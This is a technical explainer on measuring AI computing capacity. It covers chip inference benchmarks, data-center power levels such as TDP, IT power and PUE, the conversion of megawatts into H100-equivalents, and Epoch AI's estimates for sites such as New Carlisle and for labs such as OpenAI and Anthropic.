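The table compares the GB300 with Nvidia's previous-generation Hopper chips on each of these measures. The last row is Nvidia's own figure for services that need fast responses, from TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026).

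| Measure | GB300's advantage | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 times | H100 |
| Peak 8-bit throughput | 2.5 times | H100 or H200 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times | H100 |
| AgentPerf, agents per megawatt | 24 times | H200 |
| Inference Performance Index | 25 times | H100 |
| AgentPerf, agents per chip | 41 times | H200 |
| Nvidia, tokens per megawatt | up to 50 times | Hopper |

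The measured results support Epoch AI's main claim, that FLOP/s understates the GB300's advantage in agentic work by about a factor of ten, but they don't confirm the figure of 25. AgentPerf shows a larger gap than the index, even though it compares the GB300 with the H200, which has much more memory than the H100 and should narrow the gap. The two comparisons may use different models and required speeds. Nvidia also had little reason to put effort into improving its older chip's results.

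Vendors' "up to" results should be treated with particular suspicion. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports Nvidia's finding that a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on agentic coding. A Rubin has only 3.5 times the peak 8-bit FLOP/s of a GB300. The throughput ratio can reach 30 at a response speed that the GB300 rack can barely achieve, because its throughput there is close to zero. The ratio is unlikely to hold across a whole service, so an analyst who used it as a weight would probably overstate Rubin capacity by counting one megawatt of Rubins as 30 megawatts of GB300s.

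### How much one chip's result can vary

Measured results also change when the chip stays the same. TechBriefly reports that in SemiAnalysis's tests of Nvidia chips, throughput per chip doubled at some response speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, a period in which Nvidia improved its inference software. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports a larger gain from using the company's optimization system, Maxwell, to rewrite the software that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. On AgentX, the rewritten software reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, and beat every comparable published result for the GB300. doubleAI is promoting its own product, but even half that gain would exceed most differences in H100-equivalents between competing chips.

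Storage can matter as much as software, but a list of a company's chips would not show its effect. WEKA, which sells storage systems, and the cloud company Nebius tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a server with eight B300s. In each configuration, the server handled 512 active sessions, drawn from more than 5,000 real agentic coding sessions, for eight hours. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared solid-state storage for KV caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7 times. Without that storage, the server ran out of room for old caches, and 60% of its prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Adding it also raised the share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%.

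A system's throughput also depends on how many users the operator chooses to serve at once. In November 2026 results from MLPerf Endpoints, an inference benchmark from MLCommons, a Vera Rubin NVL72 system produced 804 tokens per second with five simultaneous requests and 48,929 with 1,536. Total throughput rose 61-fold, but each user's speed fell from 161 tokens per second to 32. Nine in ten requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds at the lower load and within 9.2 seconds at the higher one.

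Nexithon Technologies recommends measuring goodput instead, which is the number of requests per second that meet every target for response time. This prevents an operator from claiming high throughput achieved with delays that no customer would tolerate. But someone has to choose the targets, and a coding agent that runs overnight can tolerate delays that would make a voice assistant unusable. Calculating a single goodput figure for a fleet that serves both would require assuming a mix of the two.

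### Whether an index goes out of date

The main objection to rating chips by an inference workload is that the workload changes. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* argues that static benchmarks quickly become obsolete, and that participants often submit software built for the test, so the results don't reflect real performance. SemiAnalysis addresses this by continuously rerunning the tests with current models and software.

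That works well for someone choosing a chip this month, but it is a poor unit for tracking fleets over time. If a software update doubles the throughput of every B300, a total based on the latest results also doubles, even though nobody has installed a new chip. The doubled total correctly reflects that the world can produce more tokens, but it is the wrong measure of how much hardware a company has.

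Fixing the workload avoids this problem but requires choosing which workload to use. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took 8,000 input tokens as typical of general use, based on data showing an average of about 6,000, and 25,000 as typical of agentic coding. Three months later, AgentX was testing contexts of up to a million tokens. The choice greatly affects the total. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000, and only 500 million with 128,000.

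Developers also design models around whatever is scarce. Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache, which greatly reduces memory traffic but requires three or four times as much arithmetic for attention during decode. Many operators use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates a threefold gain for bandwidth-limited decode and a gain of 1.6 to 2 times for the whole process. Both techniques use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, which makes FLOP/s more valuable relative to bandwidth. If they keep improving, an index from 2026 will give too much weight to memory.

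The objection is sound, but it applies to H100-equivalents too. Rating chips by peak throughput means assuming a workload in which memory never limits the chip and every calculation uses the chosen number format. That is a reasonable approximation for much of training but a bad one for agents. An index based on an explicit workload at least makes its assumption visible, and Epoch AI can update the workload and recalculate past totals to match, as long as it labels each version.

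Hardware specifications don't go out of date. If a company reported its chips by type, with their total FLOP/s, memory and memory bandwidth and the number of chips in each fast-linked group, others could recalculate its inference capacity whenever models change. Fleet A's entry would be 450 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits, about 26,000 terabytes of memory and 800,000 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, in groups of eight chips.

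## What a data center's megawatts measure

Developers size data centers in megawatts because the power supply outlasts the chips and is hard to expand. Substations, transformers and grid connections usually stay in service for decades, while *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI servers last about five years. One site can therefore house several generations of chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data center that could power either 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s. Meta plans for a new chip 6 to 12 months before it is generally available.

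Outsiders can also estimate a data center's power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers uses air-quality permits, which list backup generators, and satellite images, which show substations and cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The estimate almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit document.

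These traces measure different things. Backup generators sometimes cover only part of a site's peak demand. Cooling capacity lies between the power of the computing equipment and that of the whole site, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. Misidentifying equipment can also cause large errors. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building too small to use that much. It now expects 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

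### One rack, from its chips to the grid

A megawatt figure can refer to any of several levels of a data center. The lowest is the chips' thermal design power (TDP), the power rating on a chip's datasheet. Smith and colleagues define it as the maximum heat that the cooling system has to remove, and nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat. The next three levels build on it:

Server power = number of chips × TDP × server overhead

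IT power = server power × IT overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The server overhead covers the CPUs, memory, fans and links in the same server or rack. The IT overhead covers separate network switches, storage and management computers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for all chips. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators.

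The table shows the power of one Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack at each of these levels. SemiAnalysis gives a TDP of 1,400 watts for each of the rack's 72 chips, and *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) gives a design power of 135 kilowatts for the whole rack.

| Level | Calculation | Kilowatts | Multiple of TDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (TDP) | 72 × 1.4 | 101 | 1 |
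| Server power | Design power of the rack | 135 | 1.3 |
| IT power | 135 × 1.14 | 154 | 1.5 |
| Facility power, large cloud company | 154 × 1.2 | 185 | 1.8 |
| Facility power, other operator | 154 × 1.4 | 215 | 2.1 |
| Grid connection | Average draw ÷ 50% | about 280 | 2.8 |

The last row is a much rougher estimate than the others. A grid connection's capacity is the maximum power that a data center requests from the utility, including a safety margin. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half of this capacity on average, because they need backup capacity and room for maintenance, but the evidence for that share is thin. Assuming that the IT equipment draws 80% of its capacity on average and that the average PUE is 1.145, the average draw is 141 kilowatts. Doubling this gives the estimated grid capacity.

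Some sites do not follow this order because they generate their own power, so they can have a grid connection smaller than their facility power, or none. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that a shortage of grid connections has led AI companies to generate power on site, typically with natural gas.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Epoch AI puts a data center's total power at roughly twice the summed TDP of its chips. The GB300 rack fits this rule well, with a multiple of 1.8 to 2.1. For racks with the older GB200, Epoch AI calculates a higher multiple:

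1.53 (server) × 1.14 (IT) × 1.4 (peak PUE) = 2.44

In that calculation, the chips account for 41% of the facility's power and the rest of the server for 22%. Other IT equipment takes just under 9%, and cooling and other building overheads take almost 29%. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the facility's total power falls to 2.09 times the chips' TDP.

The first two factors come from Nvidia's specifications. A server overhead of 1.53 implies about 132 kilowatts for a GB200 rack. Nvidia rates a unit of eight such racks at 1.2 megawatts, or 150 kilowatts per rack, which is 1.14 times as much. However, *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching* uses 120 kilowatts for the same rack, so even the rated power is uncertain by about 10%.

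The overhead was larger for the H100. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, start with the chip's 700-watt TDP and add about 575 watts for its share of the server. Storage, management servers and network switches bring the total to 1,389 watts per chip. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, facility power is 2.4 to 2.8 times TDP. Doubling the TDP works reasonably well for GB300 racks but would underestimate the facility power of an H100 site by roughly 15 to 30%.

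The rule has few independent checks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus at about 300 megawatts when it had 200,000 H100s and H200s. That is 2.1 times the chips' total TDP of 140 megawatts, but the 300-megawatt figure probably comes from a similar calculation. The method described in Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies TDP by 1.82 to account for other hardware, then by an average PUE. With a PUE of 1.14, this gives 290 megawatts for Colossus. A peak PUE of 1.4 would give 357 megawatts.

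Peak PUE is the right figure for deciding how much power a site needs, and average PUE for estimating a year's electricity use. The peak is usually higher because cooling takes more power on hot days. Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.145 for US facilities with AI equipment in 2024, and Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025.

PUE also depends on what counts as IT equipment. Patel and colleagues call it a very flawed metric because fans inside a server count as IT. If an operator replaced those fans with pumps that serve the whole building, the site's PUE could get worse even if its total power use fell.

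### The three fleets' TDP

The summed TDP of the example fleets excludes everything except the AI chips:

| Fleet | TDP per chip (watts) | Total TDP (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| A (100,000 B300s) | up to 1,400 | up to 140 |
| B (240,000 H100s) | 700 | 168 |
| C (300,000 H20s) | 400 | 120 |

Specifications usually list the H20 at 400 watts. Fleet A's total is an upper limit because 1,400 watts is the rating for each chip in the 72-chip rack, and fleet A uses eight-chip servers. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives about 56 kilowatts for a rack of four such servers, or 14 kilowatts each. Eight chips at 1,400 watts would leave only 2.8 kilowatts for the rest of the server, compared with 4.6 in an H100 server, so the chips probably have a lower rating in the eight-chip servers.

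Fleet C has 71% of fleet B's TDP but less than a fifth of its peak 8-bit throughput. Throughput per megawatt differs too much between chips for TDP to be used as a measure of throughput.

### Rated, budgeted and measured power

Servers usually draw less than their rated power, even during training. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements of one eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from larger training runs. The servers were rated at 10.2 kilowatts, but their average draw was at most 76% of that, or about 7.8 kilowatts, even during demanding training jobs. Estimates that used the full rating were off by 27 to 37%.

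Idle H100s draw an average of 72.5 watts, about a tenth of their TDP, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). For whole AI servers, Smith and colleagues assume idle power is 20% of the rating. Some industry experts told them it could reach 50% in data centers that keep servers ready to answer users quickly, though a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the 20% figure.

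Meta's site also has an intermediate figure, the power the company budgets for each rack. Each rack holds 36 GB200s and could draw 72 kilowatts if every component reached its peak at once, but Meta budgets only about 49 because that rarely happens. It also planned to limit each chip to 960 watts, or 80% of its TDP, to run more chips on the same power supply. After measuring the racks under load, Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts.

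The sensors in the racks' power supplies consistently read too high, so Meta used the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which closely matched readings from more accurate sensors elsewhere in the building. Meta also found that 5 to 10% of its power capacity was unused because it had distributed the racks unevenly among the electrical panels. Moving the computing racks to fix this would have required laying a lot of new fiber-optic cable.

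A data center's measured power draw can be high even when its chips aren't doing useful work. During a large training run, thousands of chips pause at the same moment to exchange results, and the swings in power can destabilize the grid. Meta therefore runs dummy calculations during the pauses. These calculations alone can make a GB200 draw nearly 800 watts.

### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt measures how fast a site uses or can use energy. A megawatt-hour is the energy used by a one-megawatt load in one hour. To get from capacity to annual energy, one has to know how heavily the site uses its equipment:

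Annual energy = IT capacity × average share in use × average PUE × 8,760 hours

Patel and colleagues give an example with 20,480 H100s, which require 28.4 megawatts of IT capacity, the maximum power of the IT equipment. They assume that the equipment draws 80% of this on average and that the PUE is 1.25. These two factors happen to cancel out, so the whole facility also draws about 28.4 megawatts on average, or 249,000 megawatt-hours a year.

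Calculating grid capacity from energy use is harder. Smith and colleagues project that US data centers will use 649 million megawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 74 gigawatts. If the sites use half of their grid capacity on average, they would need connections totaling 148 gigawatts. If they use 60%, they would need only 123 gigawatts.

Energy use can also rise with no change in capacity. In another of their scenarios, the equipment is the same, but servers running AI models are busier and draw more power when idle. This raises annual energy use by about 20%, to 782 million megawatt-hours.

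### Why two correct figures can disagree

The megawatt figure for Meta's site depends on which power is counted. The site has five buildings with a total of 60 main switchboards. Meta previously planned on 2.5 megawatts of IT power per switchboard, which gives the site's stated 150 megawatts. For this cluster it planned on 2.7, or 162 megawatts in total. Adding the 0.3 megawatts per switchboard that Meta set aside for cooling and other mechanical systems brings the total to 180 megawatts. The 83,000 chips installed there have a total TDP of only about 100 megawatts.

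The next table shows how much these choices matter at three sites. The Abilene and New Carlisle figures are Epoch AI's estimates, some of them from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Choice | Site | Lower figure (megawatts) | Higher figure (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips or all IT equipment | Meta's GB200 site | 100 | 150 |
| IT or facility power | One building at Stargate Abilene, Texas | 105 | 147 |
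| One building or the whole site | IT power at Stargate Abilene | 105 | 824 |
| Operating or planned | IT power at New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 |

Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of one Abilene building, with estimates from 139 to 190 megawatts. It settled on 147 megawatts. Dividing that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power, which is the figure Epoch AI lists for the site in September 2025, before more buildings opened.

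Large sites open in stages, so a power figure without a date can be misleading. New Carlisle had 398 megawatts of IT power in June 2025, 626 in December 2025 and 910 in March 2026. It reached about 1,037 by November 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,925 in 2028. Using the 2028 figure for November 2026 would overstate the operating capacity by 86%.

The boundary of a site is also partly a matter of judgment. Epoch AI generally groups buildings into one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner and are less than about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. Meta describes its 150-megawatt data center as part of a one-gigawatt cluster. National totals are also ambiguous, because many include ordinary servers. Smith and colleagues' figure of 148 gigawatts covers all US data centers, and they expect AI servers to account for only 55% of those data centers'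 energy use in 2030.

Companies often announce power figures without making clear whether they mean TDP, IT power or facility power. Ardestani and colleagues cite three 2025 announcements about OpenAI's plans whose titles don't specify which is meant: they refer to "6 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs", "10 Gigawatts of NVIDIA Systems" and "10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed AI accelerators". Read literally, the AMD and OpenAI-designed figures would cover only chips and the Nvidia figure would cover whole servers or racks, but companies also use such phrases loosely for the data centers that will house the equipment.

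With the overheads of a GB300 rack, chips with a total TDP of 10 gigawatts would need 18 to 21 gigawatts of facility power. If the 10 gigawatts were facility power, the chips' total TDP would be 4.7 to 5.5 gigawatts. When a company announces a figure without specifying whether it is chip TDP or facility power, the figure is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two, even if the company builds everything it has announced.

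## Converting megawatts into chips and computing power

A reader who knows that a megawatt figure means IT power needs two more numbers to turn it into computing power:

H100-equivalents = IT power ÷ IT power per chip × H100-equivalents per chip

Dividing IT power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. For example, an eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 1,454 watts, so 100 megawatts of IT power can supply about 68,800 H100s.

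Someone who knows the chips and wants the power can turn the formula around:

IT power = H100-equivalents ÷ H100-equivalents per chip × IT power per chip

The number of H100-equivalents per chip comes from datasheets and is usually the most certain input. Server power comes from Nvidia's ratings for its standard servers. For most other chips, Epoch AI multiplies the thermal design power (TDP) by 1.74, the combined server and IT overhead of a GB200 rack. The site's IT power comes from permits, satellite images or company statements.

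Outsiders often have to guess the type of chip. Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of what the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. It assumes a mix of TPU v6es and v7s for a Google data center operating in early 2026, and B200s for a Microsoft one operating by the second quarter of 2025. When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it prefers to calculate power from them, because that is more reliable than inferring it from cooling equipment.

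### What a megawatt buys

The table applies the formula to one megawatt of IT power. Most of the power figures come from Epoch AI. The Trainium3 row uses Epoch AI's projection for a planned Amazon expansion, and the Rubin row combines its 1.14 overhead with Nvidia's rating of 227 kilowatts per rack.

| System | IT power per chip (kilowatts) | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
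| A100 server | 0.93 | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100 server | 1.45 | 1 | 690 |
| Trainium2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 754 |
| Google's TPUs, v5 and later (average) | varies | varies | 1,009 |
| Trainium3 | about 1.2 | 1.27 | 1,045 |
| GB300 rack | 2.22 | 2.53 | 1,140 |
| GB200 rack | 2.09 | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 3.59 | 8.84 | 2,460 |

A gigawatt of IT power could therefore mean 340,000 H100-equivalents or almost 2.5 million.

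A newer chip doesn't always deliver more computing power per megawatt. A GB300 rack has the same 8-bit throughput as a GB200 rack but draws more power, so its 8-bit throughput per megawatt is about 6% lower. Its 4-bit throughput per megawatt is about 40% higher.

The TPU row is an average over the chips Google owns, few of which were TPU v7s in 2025. A TPU v7 provides 2.33 H100-equivalents, so it would match the GB200 rack's computing power per megawatt if it needed 1.93 kilowatts of IT power. With Epoch AI's usual overhead, that corresponds to a TDP of about 1,100 watts. With a lower TDP, it would provide more computing power per megawatt than the GB200.

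### New Carlisle

Facility power and IT power are easy to confuse, as figures for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, show. In mid-2026, Epoch AI summarized the site as having the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, without specifying the kind of power. Epoch AI's more detailed *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives 686,000 H100-equivalents and 910 megawatts of IT power for the same period. Multiplying 910 by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 1,092, so the 1.1 gigawatts is almost certainly facility power. Epoch AI also tracked facility power when it launched its database, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

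At 871 watts per chip, 910 megawatts of IT power can run 1.04 million Trainium2s. Each is worth 0.66 H100s, so the total is about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Mistaking the site's 1.1 gigawatts for IT power would raise the result to about 830,000, 21% too high. Also assuming that the site used GB200 racks would raise it to 1.33 million, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate.

A company statement is a partial check on the formula. In October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 398 megawatts, the head of Amazon Web Services said that about 500,000 Trainium2s were running there. The formula gives 457,000, or 9% fewer.

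By October 19, 2026, Epoch AI's estimate had risen to 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.24 gigawatts of facility power. Two new buildings account for the increase, adding 132,000 H100-equivalents and 127 megawatts. They provide 1,039 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 754 in the older buildings. Epoch AI lists the site as using Trainium2 chips, but it appears to have assumed Trainium3s for the new buildings. With Trainium2s throughout, the total would be 782,000 H100-equivalents.

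The opening date of the new buildings is also an estimate. Epoch AI normally assumes a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete, but added four months here because the cooling equipment looked unfinished.

Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1.75 million H100-equivalents and 1,925 megawatts of IT power in 2028. DataCenterNews US reports in *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) that the site will ultimately draw 2.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's projection implies 2.3 gigawatts of facility power, so the two figures probably describe roughly the same plan.

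### From OpenAI's gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI also uses the conversion to estimate how much compute AI developers use. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so records of chip purchases don't show how many it has. However, it has disclosed that its total power was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI first estimates how much IT power OpenAI's gigawatt figure represents. Its model assigns a 90% probability that the figure already refers to IT power. In the other 10% of cases, it treats the figure as facility power and divides it by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7. The model also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts in either direction and for errors in OpenAI's own total. The median result is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

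Epoch AI then splits that power among types of chip. OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips and rented them on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. It weights the sales by power. If Nvidia sold a million H100s that needed 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that needed 1,000, the H100s would account for 60% of the power, so 100 added megawatts would include 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s.

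Epoch AI then converts each type's power into a number of chips and adds up their H100-equivalents. The total is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. That is about 890 per megawatt, which is between the figures for H100 servers and GB200 racks.

A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending gives a similar result. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its estimated spending rate at the end of that year by the rental price of an H100-equivalent gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The match is somewhat less impressive since Epoch AI favored the IT-power reading partly because the alternative gave a surprisingly low total. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000.

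The estimate for Anthropic starts from weaker evidence, a figure of 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI, a competitor, gave in a memo to its own investors. Epoch AI allows for a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Because Anthropic uses chips from three makers, the conversion needs a blended figure. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2s account for about 52% of the power, at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt. For the rest it uses 977, the midpoint between Nvidia's recent mix of chips (945) and Google's TPUs (1,009). The blended figure is 865 per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

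Raising the Trainium2 share of the mix from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Uncertainty about power capacity matters more, and the memo's power figures don't fit the spending data so well. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but the memo gives it about 74% as much power at the end of the year. Anthropic's chips may be cheaper, much of its growth may have come late in the year, or the memo may be wrong.

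For the other three developers, Epoch AI starts from chips instead of disclosed power. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with the main evidence for each.

| Developer | Main evidence | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Known chips at its own sites | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |
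| OpenAI | Its own power disclosure | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | A competitor's estimate of its power | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | A guessed share of Google's chips | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | A guessed share of Meta's chips | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |

The interval for SpaceXAI is the narrowest because company statements give the number of chips. A power disclosure is less precise than a chip count, but it is better than knowing only the parent company's chip total and guessing how many of those chips the AI lab can use.

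### From the world's chips to gigawatts

In January 2026, Epoch AI did the reverse and estimated power capacity from chip sales. It multiplied the number of chips of each type sold by that type's TDP, added up the results and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. This gave about 30 gigawatts of facility power for all the AI chips that the major makers had sold by the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 gigawatts.

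Epoch AI's figure of over 10 gigawatts from the same month covers only the chips. Dividing 30 gigawatts by 2.5 gives a total TDP of 12 gigawatts, and multiplying that by 1.74 gives about 21 gigawatts of IT power.

For the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, that works out to about 950 per megawatt of IT power. This is very close to Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's recent chip mix, but it doesn't independently confirm that figure, because both use the same sales data and similar overheads.

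The multiplier of 2.5 is the most debatable part of the calculation because overheads differ between racks and between buildings. Using a multiplier of 1.74 for servers and other IT equipment and a peak PUE of 1.2 for every site would lower the world total to 25 gigawatts.

The 30-gigawatt figure probably also included about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that didn't exist, because Amazon didn't disclose its lower count until February. At 871 watts per chip, removing them would subtract about 1 gigawatt of IT power.

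The estimate is the power the chips would need if they all ran at full load at once. It includes chips that were still in warehouses or waiting to be installed, so it should be well above the power that AI was using.

### How far a wrong guess moves the total

The table shows how many H100-equivalents an analyst would estimate for each of the three example fleets from its IT power alone. The conversion uses 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's recent mix of chips. Fleet C's power is calculated on the assumption that the non-chip parts of an H20 server draw as much power as those of an H100 server.

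| Fleet | IT power (megawatts) | True H100e | H100e estimated from power | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100,000 B300s) | 200 | 227,000 | 189,000 | 17% too low |
| B (240,000 H100s) | 349 | 240,000 | 330,000 | 37% too high |
| C (300,000 H20s) | 333 | 45,000 | 315,000 | 7 times too high |

B's true lead over A is 6%, but the estimate puts it at 75%. It also puts C at almost the same size as B. Since the H20 was made for China, a conversion rate based on American data centers could be badly wrong for Chinese data centers.

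Other mistakes have smaller effects:

| Mistake | Effect on the estimated H100e |
|---|---|
| Taking H100s for GB200s | 76% too high |
| Taking GB200s for H100s | 43% too low |
| Taking facility power for IT power | 20 to 40% too high |
| Taking the TDP of GB300s for IT power | 37% too low |
| Using an IT overhead of 1.14 when it is really 1.35 | 18% too high |
| Using an IT overhead of 1.14 when it is really 1.00 | 12% too low |
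| Taking average draw for capacity, when the site uses 60% of it | 40% too low |

Errors in IT power and in compute per megawatt multiply. An analyst who mistook facility power for IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, and also mistook H100s for GB200s, would overestimate total compute by a factor of about 2.5. If the errors are independent, though, some will cancel out. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power is uncertain by a factor of 1.4 at 80% confidence. If compute per megawatt were uncertain by a factor of 1.3 at the same confidence level, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 1.5, rather than the 1.8 obtained by multiplying the two.

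Overhead assumptions can also go out of date. Nvidia gives a PUE of 1.25 for its Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. Dividing a Rubin site's facility power by Epoch AI's usual 1.4 would therefore underestimate its IT power by about a fifth.

The share of power in use is harder to account for because operators can change it. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Boyle of Nvidia as saying that a data center with a gigawatt of provisioned power is probably using only 600 megawatts. Nvidia has a reason to emphasize this waste because it sells a remedy, a system called MaxLPS that monitors the racks and moves power to the ones that need it. This lets an operator install more chips than the site could run at full power.

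Nvidia's example for this system has 400 Rubin chips per megawatt. With a PUE of 1.1, one megawatt of site power leaves 909 kilowatts for computing equipment, enough for four racks at their full rating of 227 kilowatts, or 288 chips. The example has 39% more chips than the ratings allow, consistent with Nvidia's projected gain of up to 40%. An analyst who divided the 909 kilowatts by the rated power per chip would undercount the chips by more than a quarter.

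Nvidia's published total of 700 exaFLOP/s for a 100-megawatt site counts 40,000 Rubins at their peak speed. The total is correct as a measure of installed computing power (354,000 H100-equivalents), but the site could supply only about 28,800 of the chips at full power at once.

### When to rely on power

When outsiders don't know how many chips a company has, power capacity is often the better evidence of its computing power, because substations are harder to hide than chip orders. It is also the better evidence for planned sites, since developers apply for permits long before they install the chips.

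In its forecast for New Carlisle, for example, Epoch AI takes the power of the next 14 buildings from an air-quality permit application that Amazon filed in May 2026, and assumes that they will hold Trainium3s. The expansion adds 888 megawatts of IT power. With Trainium2s, the finished site would have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If Amazon installed chips that matched Rubin's compute per megawatt, the site would have 3.0 million. A forecast of 1.9 gigawatts for the site could therefore be exactly right while the compute forecast was off by a factor of about two.

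Forecast dates are uncertain in either unit. Epoch AI had expected New Carlisle to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in January 2026, but later changed its estimate to March.

Power capacity is a less reliable guide to computing power when a fleet contains chips of different ages. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would have supported 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all of its chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. The true figure depends on when OpenAI added each part of its capacity. Replacing old chips causes a similar problem, because an operator that swapped H100s for GB200s would get 76% more compute from the same power capacity.

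Estimating a company's whole fleet from the power of a few known sites is also risky. Epoch AI's early estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s drew on evidence from Amazon's data centers. In a later reconstruction, Epoch AI put about a million of the chips at two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, then guessed roughly what share of all Trainium2s those sites held, which gave a total of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's count of 1.4 million is near the bottom of that range. If Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites were correct, those sites held nearly three-quarters of the chips, and the error came mainly from estimating the number of chips at other sites rather than from converting power into chips.

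Adding up known data centers doesn't give a world total. Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Chip sales are better evidence of the world total because they include the many small data centers that are hard to find in overhead imagery.

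## How the unit changes the ranking of firms and data centers

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than any other company. By the same estimates, Microsoft owned just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million, and the five firms together owned 71% of the world total. Google also owned the most chips, but Microsoft probably spent more on its fleet, and Amazon ranks between second and fourth depending on the unit.

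### Five firms in several units

Ranking the firms in other units requires knowing which chips each owns. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and of each firm's purchases give a rough answer.

Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft. Meta's share was 11% through 2024 and about 13% in 2025, while Amazon and Google each rose from 8% to about 9%. Oracle's share was roughly 5% in 2024 and 7 to 8% in 2025. These figures come from analysts' estimates, which Epoch AI adjusted to fit Nvidia's earnings calls and the firms' capital spending. Large buyers get a discount, so they can buy about 3 to 6% more chips with the same money than they could at the average price.

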